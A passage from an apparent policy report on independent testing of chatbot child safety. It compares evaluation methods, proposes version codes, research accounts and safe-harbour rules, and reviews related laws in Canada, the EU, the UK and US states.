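| AILuminate (MLCommons) | Models, with single messages | No apps or conversations |
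| Safety Index (Artificial Analysis) | Commercial models through APIs | No apps, few kinds of harm |
| SAFE-Teen (Mock and colleagues) | APIs, up to 20 turns | No apps, scenarios withheld |
| KORA Apps (KORA) | Apps, short conversations | Simulated children, US English only |
| Risk assessments (Common Sense Media) | Apps, with teen accounts | Rating depends on judgement |
| GPT-5 system card (OpenAI) | The company's own models | Outsiders can't rerun it |
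| Auditing tool (Wang and colleagues) | Apps and APIs together | No safety prompts or long conversations |

A team could combine several of these methods. It might send KORA's conversations through Wang and colleagues' tool, copy them on the API side as Mock and colleagues do, and repeat a small set of questions every day as Full Fact does. The results would still depend on guesses about the served model and the hidden parts of the app.

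### What companies would have to supply

Companies could help most by attaching a version code to every answer, in the app as well as the API. The code could change whenever the company changed the model, system prompt, router or filters, without revealing their contents. Researchers could then see whether two answers came from the same configuration and whether an update had changed the system during their test. Companies would also publish a log with the date and general purpose of each change. If a company feared that attackers would use the log to find new weaknesses, it could delay the details by a few weeks.

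Researchers would also need accounts for invented users of different ages, including linked parent accounts, and the company would have to promise not to suspend them for asking risky questions. The company might recognise these accounts and treat them more carefully. Testers could check for this by repeating some prompts on ordinary accounts.

Under legal protection, often called a safe harbour, companies would commit not to sue or ban researchers who follow agreed rules. The rules could limit the number of requests, forbid the collection of real users' data and require testers to report dangerous failures to the company before publication. This would place little burden on companies and help researchers who want to use browser automation.

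Cantor and colleagues propose a research connection that matches the app. This would remove most of the delay, but researchers would have to verify the match because, as Wang and colleagues note, audits of social media platforms have found that the data companies provide to researchers may not match what users see. If researchers sent 300 prompts through both the connection and the ordinary app, and the scores differed on 10% of them, they could measure the difference between the two failure rates to within about 4 percentage points.

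None of this would show how common each kind of conversation is. KORA's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* asks companies to share anonymised usage data, which would help testers choose realistic prompts and weight them sensibly.

### Laws and proposals

Canada's government tabled the Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, on June 10, 2026. Steel and colleagues describe it as the first Canadian bill to impose direct safety duties on AI chatbots. They argue that Canada can regulate the consumer app and the API for developers, but not the training of the model, which happens abroad. They think the bill is probably right to focus on the finished system, though they doubt this will be enough. To enforce such duties, a regulator would need tests of the app itself, since API results could lead it to blame or clear the wrong product.

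In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a way to obtain data held by very large online platforms and search engines. This applies to a chatbot only if the European Commission has designated the service as one of these. Even then, the right to existing data does not include permission to send thousands of new test messages.

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems by risk, not people, so KORA's statement that the act already treats minors as a high-risk group is loose. The act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, but it gives independent researchers no general right to test consumer apps.

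The UK's Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, covered search engines and services where users share content, so it applied to only some chatbot features. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave ministers the power to make regulated services provide information for independent research on online safety. Ministers could use this power to obtain something like a version log from any chatbot the 2023 act covers. Full Fact reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has called for new global standards for AI regulation, which could include common rules for testing.

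US state legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report*. If companies adapt their products to each state's law, testers will have to record the state as well as the country.

Reporting rules can also leave out the figures that researchers need. California's SB 243, as signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. A rise in referrals could mean that a chatbot had become better at recognising danger or that more of its users were in danger. To tell which, researchers would need to know how many conversations called for a referral.

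### Cost, privacy and misuse

Companies could reasonably object to the cost of maintaining research accounts and a separate connection, which could be a serious burden for a small developer. A law could apply the full requirements only to products with many users and require just a version log and a safe harbour from smaller companies. The testers' costs are harder to reduce, because clinicians have to write scenarios and check graders, but a shared benchmark would at least let several teams use the same work.

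The privacy objection is strong for real conversations but weak for most of the other proposals. Version codes contain no user data, and research accounts belong to invented people. Usage data are more sensitive, since even a summary could expose someone if it described a very small group. Companies could publish only broad categories and leave out those with few users.

Misuse is the most difficult objection, because attackers could practise on a connection that never suspends accounts for dangerous requests. Companies would therefore need to know who was using the connection, limit the number of requests and keep logs. But if each company decided who qualified, it could turn away its critics. An independent body could instead approve researchers under published rules, with a right of appeal. The company could still suspend an account immediately if it had evidence of a real attack.
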